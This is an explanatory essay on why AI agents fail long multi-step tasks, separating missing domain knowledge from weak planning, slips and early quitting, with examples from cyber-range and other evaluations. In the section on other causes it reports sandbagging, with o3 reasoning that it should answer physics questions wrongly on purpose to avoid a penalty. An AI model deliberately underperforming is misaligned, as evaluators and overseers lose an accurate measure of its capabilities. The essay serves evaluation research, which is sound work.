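# Why AI agents fail long tasks: separating missing domain knowledge from weak planning and persistence

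## Agents, long tasks and the ways they fail

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by taking actions through software tools, reading the results, and choosing its next action. Companies sell agents that write software and analyse data. Governments and AI developers test agents on hazardous work to learn whether a model could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network. Many of these tests set a multi-step task and record only whether the agent finished it. An agent that did not finish may have lacked specialist knowledge, or it may have known enough but planned badly, made a slip, or stopped too early. The cause matters most when the task is dangerous, because an outside helper can make up for some of these shortcomings much more easily than others.

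### What an agent consists of

A language model takes in text and produces text. It keeps no memory between calls, and it can write a command but needs other software to run it. This software, called the scaffold, gives the model its instructions and descriptions of its tools, runs the commands the model writes, returns the results, and manages how much of the earlier work stays in the model's input. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) uses "scaffold" only for the instructions, tool descriptions and memory, and "harness" for the program that runs the loop. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing, treats the two words as synonyms, and this broader sense is more useful for interpreting test results. The guide also points out that testing "an agent" means testing the model and the scaffold together. The same model may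 fail in one scaffold and pass in another, so it is risky to conclude from a failure that the model cannot do the task.

An agent's run is a loop. The model writes a message, usually some reasoning followed by a tool call. The scaffold executes the call and adds the output or error message to the text that the model reads next. A loop may take a handful of calls or thousands of steps (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026, *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*). It ends when the model decides that it is done, or when it reaches a limit on steps, time or money.

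One common limit is the token budget, which caps how many tokens an agent may use in one attempt. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, often a short word or part of a longer one. Reasoning and the long error log from a failed installation both count against the budget, so it is a rough measure of the effort allowed.

A transcript is the full record of one attempt. According to *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, by the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, a typical transcript contains the task instruction, the agent's messages, its tool calls and the outputs of those tools. Some transcripts are as long as a novel. The outcome is separate from the transcript. In Anthropic's example, an agent may say at the end of its transcript that it has booked a flight, but the outcome depends on whether the airline's database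 holds a reservation. A pass rate, the share of attempts with the right outcome, shows how often an agent fails but not why, which is the Institute's first reason for reading transcripts.

### A task of ten steps

Suppose a psychologist has published a survey experiment on whether a short warning makes people less likely to believe false headlines. The data and the analysis scripts, written in the statistical language R, sit in a public archive. An agent receives the archive, a budget of two million tokens and one instruction: rerun the analysis and report, to three decimal places, the effect of the warning in the main model of Table 2, or write "No Data" if the archive lacks the data for it. The correct answer is −0.118. A competent analyst might proceed like this:

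1. Read the instruction and the archive's README file.
2. Work out which scripts produce Table 2, and in what order they run.
3. Install the R packages that those scripts use.
4. Replace file paths that point to a folder on the psychologist's old laptop.
5. Merge the two waves of the survey.
6. Drop the respondents who failed an attention check.
7. Write a function that weights the remaining respondents to match the population. The psychologist left it out of the archive, but the README names the method and the census figures are there.
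8. Fit the regression.
9. Compare the sample size and averages with those in the README.
10. Write the coefficient into the answer file.

The experiment is invented, but obstacles like these are common. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) gave agents tasks in a similar format. The problems they recorded included paths hard-coded to someone's own disk, undeclared packages, and calls to functions since removed from a library. In *Automating Computational Reproducibility in Social Science*, Shah, Hopfgartner and Bleier (2026) deliberately planted faults in working archives. These ranged from a wrong path or a missing package to absent functions and missing analytical logic, the problem at step 7. Strong agents now complete most tasks of this kind, so the failures below are meant as illustrations rather than forecasts.

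### Knowledge, planning, execution and persistence

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) separates three ingredients of a long task: planning, execution and knowledge. Planning is deciding which steps to take and in what order, execution is carrying them out, and knowledge is information about the different types of step and how to combine them. The list should also include persistence, since an agent can have all three and still stop at the first obstacle.

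Domain knowledge is the facts, methods and practical skill of a field, some of it written down and some of it tacit. On the example task, it matters most at step 7. According to the README, the psychologist used "raking", which means adjusting the sample's weights to match the census on age, then sex, then region, and repeating the cycle because each adjustment disturbs the earlier ones. An agent could learn this from one paragraph of a textbook. Without that knowledge, it adjusts once for each characteristic and moves on. The code runs without an error, the regression looks normal, and the agent submits the wrong answer, −0.127.

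As an example of a planning failure, suppose that the archive holds fourteen scripts and only three of them feed Table 2. The agent sets out to repair all fourteen in alphabetical order. Its repairs are competent, but it runs out of tokens on the ninth script. The budget was ample for a sensible plan, though a reader might blame it because the transcript ends with a message about the budget. A bigger budget might have let the agent finish, but *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) counts managing a token budget as a capability in its own right.

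An execution failure can be as small as completing nine steps correctly and then copying −0.118 from the screen into the answer file as −0.181. Slips like this matter more as tasks get longer. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the other steps, and never corrects a mistake, then it completes *t* steps with probability *p*^*t*. At 95% per step, that is about 60% for ten steps and 0.6% for a hundred. Sinha and colleagues offer this arithmetic only as an intuition, because real models' accuracy changes during a run and they sometimes correct their own errors. They also argue that other researchers have mistaken execution failures for an inability to reason or plan, possibly because carrying out a known plan seems too mundane to be the hard part.

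Persistence is continuing to work productively after setbacks, for as long as the budget allows. At step 3 of the example, the newest version of one package fails to install on the machine's older version of R. The agent tries twice, gets the same error, and writes "No Data" with nine tenths of its budget unused. An older version of the package would have installed. The AI Security Institute calls it resigning when an agent concludes that the task is unsolvable or starts asking the user for help. An early stop can also look like success, as when an agent gets a number at step 8, skips the check at step 9 and reports that it has finished. Stopping is sometimes right, however. Alizadeh and colleagues include tasks for which the data really are missing, so "No Data" is the correct answer and an agent that reports a number has failed.

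General agentic competence consists of planning, execution and persistence, to the extent that these skills carry over from one field to another. An agent that plans well only on statistics tasks has something closer to domain knowledge, and we could infer little from its results on the headline experiment about how it would plan work in a virology laboratory.

### Why "planning persistence" is two things

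The phrase "planning persistence" covers several abilities, and an agent can have one without another. One agent draws up exactly the ten steps listed above but quits at step 3. Another keeps working but never revises its plan. It decides that the missing weighting function must be hidden in some public package and installs one package after another until it runs out of tokens.

*Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction in studying how scores rise with working time. The rise depends on persistence, the fraction of runs still going, and on progress, how much those runs improve. Counting hours worked measures only persistence. The two also need different remedies. A scaffold can override the model's attempt to stop and tell it to keep working. That may help the agent with the good plan, but the agent hunting through packages would just install more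 of them.

Some failures don't fit neatly under one heading. The agent that quit at step 3 may not have known that R users can install older versions of a package. If so, a lack of knowledge caused what looks like a lack of persistence. Another agent might compute the weights at step 6 and then drop the inattentive respondents, so that the remaining sample no longer matches the population. This is a planning error by definition, because the steps are in the wrong order. But anyone trained in survey methods would have known the right order, so missing knowledge may also explain the error. Deciding which label fits requires a stricter definition of "cause".

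### Failures with other causes

Some failures reveal nothing about either knowledge or general competence. An evaluator has to rule these out before arguing about the rest.

An agent may fail a task because the model refuses to do it. A cautious model might decline to process the headline survey on privacy grounds, since it contains political opinions and postcodes. Kirgis and colleagues distinguish hard refusals, in which the model explicitly declines, from soft ones, in which it stops engaging without explanation. A soft refusal is easy to mistake for a lack of persistence. The model's provider may also run an automatic filter that flags the attempt as a policy violation. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, so refusals should be more common in tests of hazardous work than in tests of survey statistics.

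Tools can be broken or missing. If the test machine blocks the server from which R downloads its packages, and there are no local copies, even a skilled agent can't get past step 3. The psychologist's hard-coded file paths are different because the agent can fix them, and doing so is part of the task. The scaffold can also be at fault. Kirgis and colleagues describe conflicting instructions from the benchmark, the scaffold and the model's system prompt. A token budget too small for any reasonable plan is a borderline case. They observe that it distorts a test of the model's general ability, but not a test of how the model performs within that budget.

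Grading also goes wrong for mundane reasons. A grader that requires an exact match may reject "−.118" when the reference answer is "−0.118". The reference answer may also vary from run to run. Alizadeh and colleagues worked through one candidate question by hand three times and got 2.32, 2.34 and 2.38 because the analysis involved randomness, so they discarded the question. If they had used any one of those values as the key, an agent that worked correctly could have failed.

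Ambiguous instructions have much the same effect. If the instruction had asked only for "the effect of the warning", an agent might reasonably have reported a coefficient from another model in Table 2. Anthropic describes a real case from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, in which an instruction asks for a script without saying where to save it, but the grader looks for the file in one particular place. In its guide, Anthropic proposes that two experts in the field should independently reach the same verdict on whether an attempt passed. It also warns that when a strong model fails every one of many attempts at a task, the cause is more often a broken task than an incapable agent.

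The last of these causes is deliberate underperformance, which researchers call sandbagging. Kirgis and colleagues reproduce reasoning in which OpenAI's model o3 wrote that doing too well on physics questions would bring a penalty, so it should answer incorrectly on purpose. On the example task, a sandbagging agent could compute −0.118 and submit −0.181. The outcome would be the same as that of the copying slip, and the transcript might be too, unless the agent wrote down its intention.

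### Danger thresholds

A danger threshold is a level of dangerous capability at which a developer or government has said that stronger safeguards are needed. METR, a research group that tests AI models, compared twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It uses the term "capability thresholds" for levels at which specific abilities would pose severe risk and require new mitigations. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes such policies as typically built from if-then commitments, in which the developer takes specified measures if a model reaches the level. The wording differs between companies and fields.

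Failed tasks are part of the evidence that a model is still below such a level, but the strength of that evidence depends on who could supply what was missing. The agent that had never learned raking needs one page of a manual, or a colleague who has taken a course in survey methods. The agent that ran out of tokens needs someone to pay for more. If a hazardous task fails for reasons like these, a user with a little expertise or money may be able to complete it, so the failed test is little reassurance. Bad planning and frequent slips are harder for a user to make up for. A helper would have to check every line and redraw the plan whenever it went wrong, and would eventually be doing the task alone, although a better scaffold might take over some of the checking. Some missing knowledge is also hard to supply, since practical skill at a laboratory bench takes training. If a model failed only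 because it refused, the result shows that its safeguards held on that occasion, but not what it could do without them.

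## What it takes to name the cause of a failure

The agent discussed earlier submitted −0.127 because it adjusted the survey weights once and moved on. To say that missing knowledge caused this failure is to claim that the agent would have submitted −0.118 in an attempt that never happened, one in which it knew how raking works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) describes the philosopher David Lewis's view that a cause makes "a difference from what would have happened without it". A lack of knowledge is an absence rather than an event, but Lewis later widened his theory to include absences, such as a gardener's failure to water plants that then die.

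The same agent may pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so the definition has to allow for chance. In Lewis's version for outcomes that involve chance, an effect depends on a cause if the effect would have been much less likely without it. Missing knowledge therefore caused the failure if the agent would have been much less likely to fail with the knowledge. Checking this requires comparing failure rates over many attempts with and without the knowledge. One success after a hint proves little, because an agent that passes half the time will also pass half the time after a useless hint. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) measures this chance variation by having the model decide again at one step, with nothing else changed, and running the attempt forward many times.

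Identifying the cause of a failure requires rerunning the task with the suspected cause changed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that a label based only on a finished transcript cannot distinguish a cause of the failure from something that merely accompanied it. If an agent complains about its budget and then fails, the transcript shows the complaint but not whether a larger budget would have helped.

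### When an agent has two shortcomings

Suppose an agent has never heard of raking, which step 7 requires, and quits at step 3 when the package fails to install. Giving it a page on raking changes nothing, because it still quits at step 3. If it is made to continue, it reaches step 7 and fails there. When each fix is tested alone, neither shortcoming seems to matter. Philosophers call this preemption, because quitting ended the attempt before the missing knowledge could. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) describes the usual solution, which is to ask whether a factor makes the difference once some other suitable condition holds. If the agent keeps working, knowing about raking does make the difference.

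To see this, an evaluator needs four conditions rather than two. In an invented example, an agent succeeds on a set of tasks 10% of the time unaided and 30% of the time when given the relevant knowledge. If it is given persistence instead, for example by a scaffold that rejects early attempts to stop and prompts it to try another approach, it succeeds 20% of the time. With both, it succeeds 80% of the time.

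Knowledge alone adds 20 points to the 10% baseline, and persistence alone adds 10. If the two gains added up, the agent with both would reach 40%. It reaches 80%, a gain of 70 points. The 40 points that neither factor produces alone are the interaction, calculated as 80 − 30 − 20 + 10.

Interactions this large do occur. In *Diagnosis Before Recovery*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave an agent two kinds of help, separately and together, on 134 simulated household chores. One was a prompt on how to recover from trouble, and the other was a list of possible actions cut down to the twelve most promising. The agent solved 53 chores with neither, 52 with the prompt, 58 with the short list and 119 with both. The separate gains add up to about 3 percentage points, while the joint gain is 49. With the full list, the prompt led the agent to attempt more commands that the simulation rejected, so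 the advice didn't help until the list was shorter. Wang and colleagues ran each condition once, on one model, and treat the two small differences as noise, but the joint gain of 66 chores is far too large to be noise. The two kinds of help don't correspond to knowledge and persistence, so the result doesn't show how those combine.

Interactions can also be negative, when one kind of help makes another redundant. In *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?*, Jin, Du and colleagues (2026) gave a small model an 18-word instruction to answer reading questions with the shortest phrase possible. The instruction added 66.2 points in a minimal scaffold, but only 2.2 in a scaffold that already enforced the answer format and fed back errors. Someone who tested only the second scaffold would have concluded that the instruction hardly mattered.

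The size of an interaction also depends on the scale. In the invented example, knowledge triples the success rate and persistence doubles it. If we expected the effects to multiply, we would predict 60% with both, leaving an interaction of only 20 points. The scale can even change the interaction's sign. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, doubled the length of an arithmetic task and found that this lowered accuracy on the early steps by 5.9 percentage points more when each step used the previous result than when the steps were independent. In log odds, the drop was larger when the steps were independent.

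### Dividing the credit

People often want a single number for each cause, and they usually get it from the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain. It averages what each factor adds over every order in which the factors could be introduced. In the example, knowledge adds 20 points if it comes first and 60 if it comes after persistence, so its share is 40. Persistence adds 10 points if it comes first and 50 if it comes after knowledge, so its share is 30.

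The Shapley value divides the full 70 points among the factors and gives equal shares to factors that contribute identically. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) lists these two properties among a set that no other division fully satisfies. *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition* (2023) shows that the calculation is equivalent to splitting every interaction evenly among the factors involved. Here each factor receives half of the 40-point interaction, giving totals of 20 + 20 = 40 and 10 + 20 = 30. The even split comes from the Shapley rule rather than from any observation of the agent.

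Very different agents can therefore end up with the same shares:

| Agent | Neither | Knowledge only | Persistence only | Both | Interaction | Shapley shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs both | 10% | 30% | 20% | 80% | +40 | 40 and 30 |
| Gains add up | 10% | 50% | 40% | 80% | 0 | 40 and 30 |
| Either will nearly do | 10% | 70% | 60% | 80% | −40 | 40 and 30 |

Supplying only a manual would raise the first agent to 30%, the second to 50% and the third to 70%. The shares don't show this difference, or how much an agent loses when a factor is removed. If the first agent has both factors, removing knowledge lowers its result by 60 points, not 40. *Shapley Sets* (2023) makes the same point with the function *x*₁ + 2*x*₂*x*₃, evaluated where all three inputs equal 1 and their averages are 0. Each input gets an equal share, although changing *x*₂ or *x*₃ has twice the effect of changing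 *x*₁.

The geneticist Lewontin (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, first published in 1974, rejected dividing an outcome among its causes when those causes interact. If two men build a wall by each laying bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting the bricks. But when one man's job is the mortar and the other's is the bricklaying, comparing the volumes of the two materials tells us nothing about who contributed more. Lewontin was criticizing the practice of dividing human traits between genes and environment, and he added that any such division holds only for the mix of conditions sampled. The same applies to agents. If every scaffold in a study already keeps the first agent working, knowledge adds 60 points and persistence never shows up as a cause. If none of them does, knowledge adds only 20 points.

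Publishing all four success rates is safer. If a summary is necessary, *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) describes one that reports interactions separately and would give 20, 10 and 40 here.

### Why the pass rate is not enough

Most tests measure only the first of the four conditions, which reveals little about why an agent fails. Suppose two agents attempt tasks of twenty steps. The first has no particular gap in its knowledge but gets each step right only 96.6% of the time, so it completes all twenty with probability 0.966²⁰, or about 50%. The second also passes 50% of its tasks, but it always gets nineteen of the steps right and fails half the time on the remaining one, a specialist step like raking.

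If each agent gets a perfect hint at one step, the careless agent can still slip at the other nineteen, so its success rate rises only to 0.966¹⁹, or about 52%. The other agent's success rate rises to 100% if the hint covers its specialist step.

Retries give different information. If slips are random and each attempt starts afresh, the careless agent succeeds at least once in four attempts about 94% of the time. For the specialist step, the effect of retries depends on why the model fails half the time. If half the tasks need a fact the model knows and the other half need one it never knows, the success rate stays at 50% however many times it retries. But if the model chooses at random between two plausible methods on every attempt, retries help it as much as they help the careless agent.

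| Why the agent passes half its tasks | Hint at the specialist step | At least one success in four attempts | Success on both of two attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random slips over twenty steps | 52% | 94% | 25% |
| Never knows the fact that half the tasks need | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Guesses between two methods each time | 100% | 94% | 25% |
| Always chooses an unworkable plan on half the tasks | 50% | 50% | 50% |

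No single column in the table separates all four rows. Retries show whether a failure recurs or varies between attempts, but a recurring failure may come from a bad plan, a missing fact or a broken grader. Retries are also less useful in practice than the table implies, because someone has to recognise the successful attempt. On the headline task, four attempts might produce four different coefficients, with nothing to show which is correct.

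In real tests, agents often get the same result each time they repeat a task. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data by Nguyen and Fithian, in which 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all passes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. So much of what looks like chance in a pass rate is a stable difference between tasks, whatever its cause.

Jin and colleagues found that raising the agent's budget improved its score on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, by at most 0.1 points, whereas the gap between the best and worst models was 61 points. More time to work does not help much when the agent lacks a fact and cannot find it.

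### The horizon formula

The arithmetic of the careless agent also gives the length of task that an agent can complete at a chosen success rate. With *p* again the probability of getting a step right, the agent completes *H* steps with probability *p*^*H*. Setting this equal to *s*, the success rate we want, and taking logarithms gives *H* ln(*p*) = ln(*s*), so

*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*).

At 96.6% accuracy per step, the horizon for a 50% success rate is 20 steps. At 99% it is 69, and at 99.9% it is 693. When *p* is close to 1, the 50% horizon is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. Sinha and colleagues argue from this that small gains in accuracy on short tasks can hide large gains on long ones. The horizon for an 80% success rate is only about a third as long as for 50%, as Ord (2025) pointed out in *Is there a half-life for the success rates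 of AI agents?*, which applied the same model to METR's data.

The derivation makes two assumptions: each step has the same chance of success, independent of the others, and the agent never corrects a mistake. Both often fail for real models, and the first fails for the agent with the specialist step. The formula would give that agent a horizon of 20 steps, but if the task had 20 more routine steps, its pass rate would stay at 50%, while the careless agent's would fall to 25%.

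A curve of success rate against task length does not show how the risk of failure changes within a task. Ord at first thought that METR's curve fitted a constant risk of failure for each minute a human would need to do the task. In 2026 he concluded instead that the risk declines as a task proceeds. Zhao shows that the curve cannot support this conclusion either, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same shape. Suppose an agent gets 99% of steps right on half the tasks and 90% on the other half, at every length. Going from zero to ten steps cuts its overall success rate by 37%, the next ten steps by 25% and the ten after that by 17%. The risk per step is constant within each task, but it seems to fall because hard tasks make up a shrinking share of the successes as tasks get longer.

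### The boundary between knowledge and competence

Even a complete set of experiments leaves open how to classify some failures, because some skills depend on both domain knowledge and general competence. Knowing when to look something up requires some sense of what the field contains, but it also requires noticing when you are guessing, which a good worker in any field does. Recovering from trouble also takes both. For example, raking sometimes fails to settle on stable weights because one group in the sample is nearly empty. A survey statistician would merge that group with a neighbouring one and carry on. An agent that instead reruns the same code until its budget runs out looks like a poor planner, but a sentence of advice from the statistician would have fixed the problem.

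Jin and colleagues' work on SimpleQA shows how missing knowledge and poor judgement can contribute to the same failure. Their small model answered 5% of the questions correctly unaided. Telling it to request facts it couldn't recall removed most of its wrong guesses, but its accuracy fell to 2% when nobody answered the requests. Accuracy rose to 60% when it received source passages in reply to each request, and to 72% when the passages came with every question. The model clearly lacked facts, but without the instruction it guessed instead of asking. It might therefore have left a search tool unused, and an evaluator who saw this could fairly have blamed its judgement.

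Knowledge supplied to an agent can also include planning. The agents in *GUIDE* (2026) operate ordinary computer programs with the help of instructions extracted from web videos, and some of those instructions are whole workflows, which the paper calls "planning knowledge". An agent's success after receiving a workflow doesn't show whether it had lacked the facts or the ability to put them in order. A poorly matched workflow can also do harm. One agent, asked only to convert an image file, followed a video about installing a plugin and wasted 13 steps before failing.

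Sinha and colleagues define knowledge to include how to combine steps, so it overlaps with planning. A tighter definition would shift the boundary between the two but still leave some overlap. An evaluator can report which page the agent received, whether the scaffold let it stop, and how often it succeeded with and without each form of help. Readers who disagree about whether the page contained knowledge or a plan can still use those results.

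## Giving the agent a hint or the missing knowledge

An evaluator who suspects that an agent lacked certain information can supply it as an oracle hint, which is correct help from someone who knows the solution. If the agent then succeeds much more often, the hint gave it something it needed. It is harder to tell what that was, because a hint that conveys a fact may also shorten the task, give away part of the answer, or restart an agent that had quit.

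### OpenAI's cyber range test

A cyber range is a simulated computer network for practising attacks. OpenAI (2025) introduced one in the system card for o3 and o4-mini, the safety report released with the models in April, and tested each model on it with three levels of help. At the first level, the agent received only the goal and a login key. At the second it received a rough plan, and at the third it received partial solver code, a program that does some of the work.

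The range had a harder scenario that imitated the network of a small online retailer, and an easier one with only two machines and a short path to the goal. According to OpenAI, the retailer scenario used known techniques, and the models should have had some success with each of them in isolation. The scenario was difficult because the agent had to find the weaknesses, exploit them in realistic software, and work out the order of the steps.

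OpenAI ran 30 trials per condition on the retailer scenario and 16 on the easier one. For the goal-only and plan conditions it reported pass@12, the estimated chance that at least one of twelve attempts succeeds. For the solver-code condition it reported pass@1, the success rate of a single attempt.

| Scenario | Goal only | Rough plan | Partial solver code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online retailer | No model succeeded | No model succeeded | o3 and o4-mini succeeded with "reasonably high accuracy" |
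| Two machines | No model succeeded | No model succeeded | o3 and o4-mini succeeded with high accuracy; o1 and o3-mini also succeeded |

The change of metric doesn't undermine the comparison, because the models failed under pass@12, the more lenient metric, and passed under the stricter one.

OpenAI also recorded which intermediate milestones each model reached. Given only the goal, the models made little progress in the retailer scenario. With the plan, o3 and o4-mini got much further, because it named the relevant parts of the network and their rough order. Both then got stuck at the same milestone and passed it only with solver code. In the easier scenario, o4-mini reached every recorded milestone unaided but could not carry out the final exploit. OpenAI calls the milestones a rough measure because it left out some necessary ones that were hard to detect automatically.

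Refusals were probably not the main reason the models failed in the retailer scenario. OpenAI tested versions of o3 and o4-mini that it had trained to answer even unsafe requests, and they failed without the code too. Versions with web browsing also failed, so the models could not make up for what they lacked by looking things up.

### Was specialist execution the bottleneck?

o3 and o4-mini may have lacked the specialist skill to carry out a hard step. They failed when given a plan but succeeded when given code, and their failed runs got stuck in the same place. Random slips would probably have made different runs fail at different points.

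But solver code also leaves the agent with less to do. An agent that has all the knowledge it needs and gets each of twenty equally difficult steps right 80% of the time would complete the whole task in about 1% of attempts, so it would have a 71% chance of failing all 30 trials. If solver code took care of seventeen steps, the agent would succeed 51% of the time. An evaluator would see the same pattern OpenAI did, with no successes without the code and frequent successes with it, even though this agent wasn't missing any knowledge. The shared sticking point is evidence against this explanation, but it could contain several steps if some of the missing milestones belong there. OpenAI describes the code only as partial, so we can't work out how many steps it removed.

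It would have helped to include a fourth condition in which the agent received code for the routine steps and had to do only the specialist step itself. If the agent still failed, the specialist step would probably be the obstacle, but if it succeeded, the length of the task would be at least part of the problem.

The evidence is clearer for OpenAI's older models, which struggled with the retailer scenario even when they had the solver code, and did not always read it properly. OpenAI attributes the better results of o3 and o4-mini to improved tool use and instruction following, which helped them stay focused on the goal and run complex commands correctly. An agent that fails to read the code it has been given has a general weakness, though it may also lack domain knowledge.

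The newer models had general shortcomings too. Pattern Labs, a security company, tested o3 on separate hacking challenges for the same system card. It found that the model sometimes mistook a minor setback for a serious failure and abandoned its whole strategy. Something similar may have happened on the range.

The small number of trials is another reason for caution, because a model with a reported pass@12 of zero might still often succeed when given twelve tries. If an agent fails all 30 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 9.5% (the 95% confidence limit). At that rate, it would have a 70% chance of succeeding at least once in twelve attempts. If it fails all of 16 attempts, the corresponding figures are 17% and 89%.

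### What later versions of the range found

In August 2025, OpenAI published results for GPT-5 on an expanded range of five scenarios. It kept the goal-only and plan conditions but dropped solver code "due to the ease of the task", and it ran 30 trials of each test. ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI had released in July, succeeded in 1 of 30 trials on the two-machine scenario, after failing all 16 of its earlier attempts.

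The larger model, gpt-5-thinking, solved nothing unaided, while the smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini solved the two-machine scenario twice. With the plan, the smaller model also became the first to solve the retailer scenario. OpenAI thinks it probably did better because it typically worked longer. Greater knowledge is unlikely to be the reason, since smaller models generally know less, as OpenAI had noted in April when comparing o4-mini with o3. If working longer was enough to get from the plan to a solution, a lack of specialist skill can't fully explain the earlier failures. But the two models differ in other ways, so a fair test would vary run length within one model.

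OpenAI also graded the scenarios by the depth of expertise and length of the action chain they required. A "light" scenario needed either deep expertise and a short chain, or shallow expertise and a longer chain. A "medium" scenario needed both deep expertise and a long chain. One of the new light scenarios required no deep expertise, only a mostly linear sequence of actions, yet it is not listed among the scenarios that the two GPT-5 models solved with the plan. This is only one scenario, but it suggests that a plan may not be enough even when a task requires little specialist knowledge.

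By December 2025, the published results no longer included runs with hints. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) counted a scenario as passed if a model solved it at least once in 16 unaided trials. All three models in its table passed both of the original scenarios. These models differed from o3 in both knowledge and general competence, so their success doesn't show what o3 had been missing.

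OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) used the same scoring on fifteen scenarios, of which the new model solved twelve. It mentions one experiment with hints, in a scenario that involved analysing a compiled program. Earlier models had succeeded only when OpenAI gave them the memory addresses they needed, whereas GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded without them. Even an expert wouldn't know these addresses in advance and would have to work them out from the program, so the hint replaced skilled work.

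In another scenario, the idea was simple but the agent had to keep coordinating its work over an unreliable connection. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to do this reliably, which OpenAI interprets as better control and recovery over long tasks. The system card doesn't report how much help the model would have needed to solve the three scenarios it still failed. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.4 Thinking still had a section on the range, but the tests listed for GPT-5.6 in July 2026 don't include it.

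### Perfect documents for a business-software agent

A hint that supplies only reference material leaves the agent to do the rest of the task itself. *Grounding LLM Agents in Business Processes* (Khan and Farea, 2026) uses this design with agents that operate business software. A typical request is to create a purchase order and then record that the goods have arrived. The agent has to find the right services in a catalogue, fill in the required fields, and use codes that the system accepts, such as "NB" for a standard order.

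The agent normally searches the catalogue itself and often misses something. In the oracle condition, Khan and Farea gave it the correct documents for every request. They tested two agents built on the same 30-billion-parameter model. One received detailed specifications, including the order of business steps, and the other normally received short summaries. Each agent attempted 26 requests three times, for 78 runs per condition.

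| Agent | Own search | Correct documents supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed specifications | 19.2% completed (15 runs) | 25.6% completed (20 runs) |
| Short summaries | 29.5% completed (23 runs) | 35.9% completed (28 runs) |

With perfect documents, each agent completed only five more runs, which could be noise given so few requests. Khan and Farea found that most failures came from agents not using their tools or submitting incomplete records. The agents also rarely tried again after the system rejected a record. One did so in 2 of its 78 runs, and the other never did.

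These results support Pakhomov and Nijkamp's warning about naming causes from transcripts alone. When the agent with detailed specifications searched for documents itself, it missed a needed document in 43 of its 63 failures. Anyone reading those transcripts might have blamed the missing information and expected the correct documents to prevent many of these failures. But the agent completed only 26% of runs in the oracle condition, where it was given the correct documents, compared with 43% of the runs in which its own search found them all. The most likely explanation for the gap is that requests with easily found documents were also easier to carry out.

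In a second experiment, Khan and Farea used 56 requests that implied a particular code without naming it. With short summaries, 100 of the 127 runs in which the agent tried to create a record contained an invalid call, and the agent invented codes 60 times. Khan and Farea then added the lists of valid codes to the summaries. The agent stopped inventing codes, but 59 of 128 such runs still contained an invalid call, because the lists didn't cover how to structure a record. With the full specifications, only 3 of 101 such runs contained an invalid call.

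The missing lists clearly caused the invented codes but not most of the other errors. The success rate alone would not have shown this. The results overstate the benefit of the full specifications for two reasons. The simulated system checked each record against the same lists the agent had received. The agent with the specifications also did nothing in 45 of its 168 runs, compared with 19 for the agent with summaries, so it had fewer chances to make a mistake. But the model is small by current standards, and larger ones may make better use of the same documents.

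### Asking an expert in Minecraft

In *Requesting Expert Reasoning*, Wang, He and Lu (2026) let an agent ask experienced players for help in the video game Minecraft. The agent sometimes didn't know a basic rule, such as that mining stone requires a pickaxe. At other times it knew the rule but lacked a practical strategy. For example, it might wander the surface looking for stone, when any regular player would dig down.

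Ten players each took the agent through fifteen tasks. On the hard tasks, which take six to nine steps, the agent succeeded 10% of the time on its own, 68% when a player read its action log and gave advice, and 82% when a second language model questioned the player and turned the answers into a plan.

Missing knowledge may not explain the whole increase from 10% to 68%, because the players supplied more than facts. They could see what the agent had been doing and diagnose its mistake. Their advice could also trigger a scripted movement, such as walking straight ahead for ten seconds to get out of a desert. That movement might explain some of the gain, since no condition included it without the advice. The agent working alone could also retry after a failure, so a second chance doesn't explain the gain.

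The further increase to 82% probably has little to do with game knowledge, because Wang and colleagues trained the questioning model only on a general question-answering dataset with nothing about Minecraft in it. Better questions and clearer plans helped the agent use what the players knew. They also cut the players' time on a hard task from 310 seconds to 79.

The timing of the advice also mattered. When the agent had to make a stone pickaxe, its success rate fell sharply if it was allowed to fail more than three times before asking for advice. Wang and colleagues suggest that by then it had often got into a situation it couldn't recover from. So a hint that fails late in an attempt might have worked earlier, and an evaluator who tried it only at the end would wrongly conclude that the agent didn't need the information.

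### Benchmarks with and without expert background

Some benchmarks build in this comparison by offering every task with and without expert knowledge. SciCode (Tian et al., 2024) consists of programming problems from scientific research, with optional background written by scientists. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model in the original tests, solved 4.6% of the problems without the background and 12.3% with it. ScienceAgentBench (Chen et al., 2024) has 102 data-analysis tasks taken from published papers. Its best agent solved 32.4% of them without expert knowledge and 34.3% with it, a difference of two tasks.

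The gap was larger on SciCode, but the benchmarks differ in too many ways for us to tell why. For example, agents on ScienceAgentBench could run code and correct errors, which might have reduced their need for background knowledge. Both sets of results come from 2024 models, so they are a poor guide to how much background knowledge would help current models.

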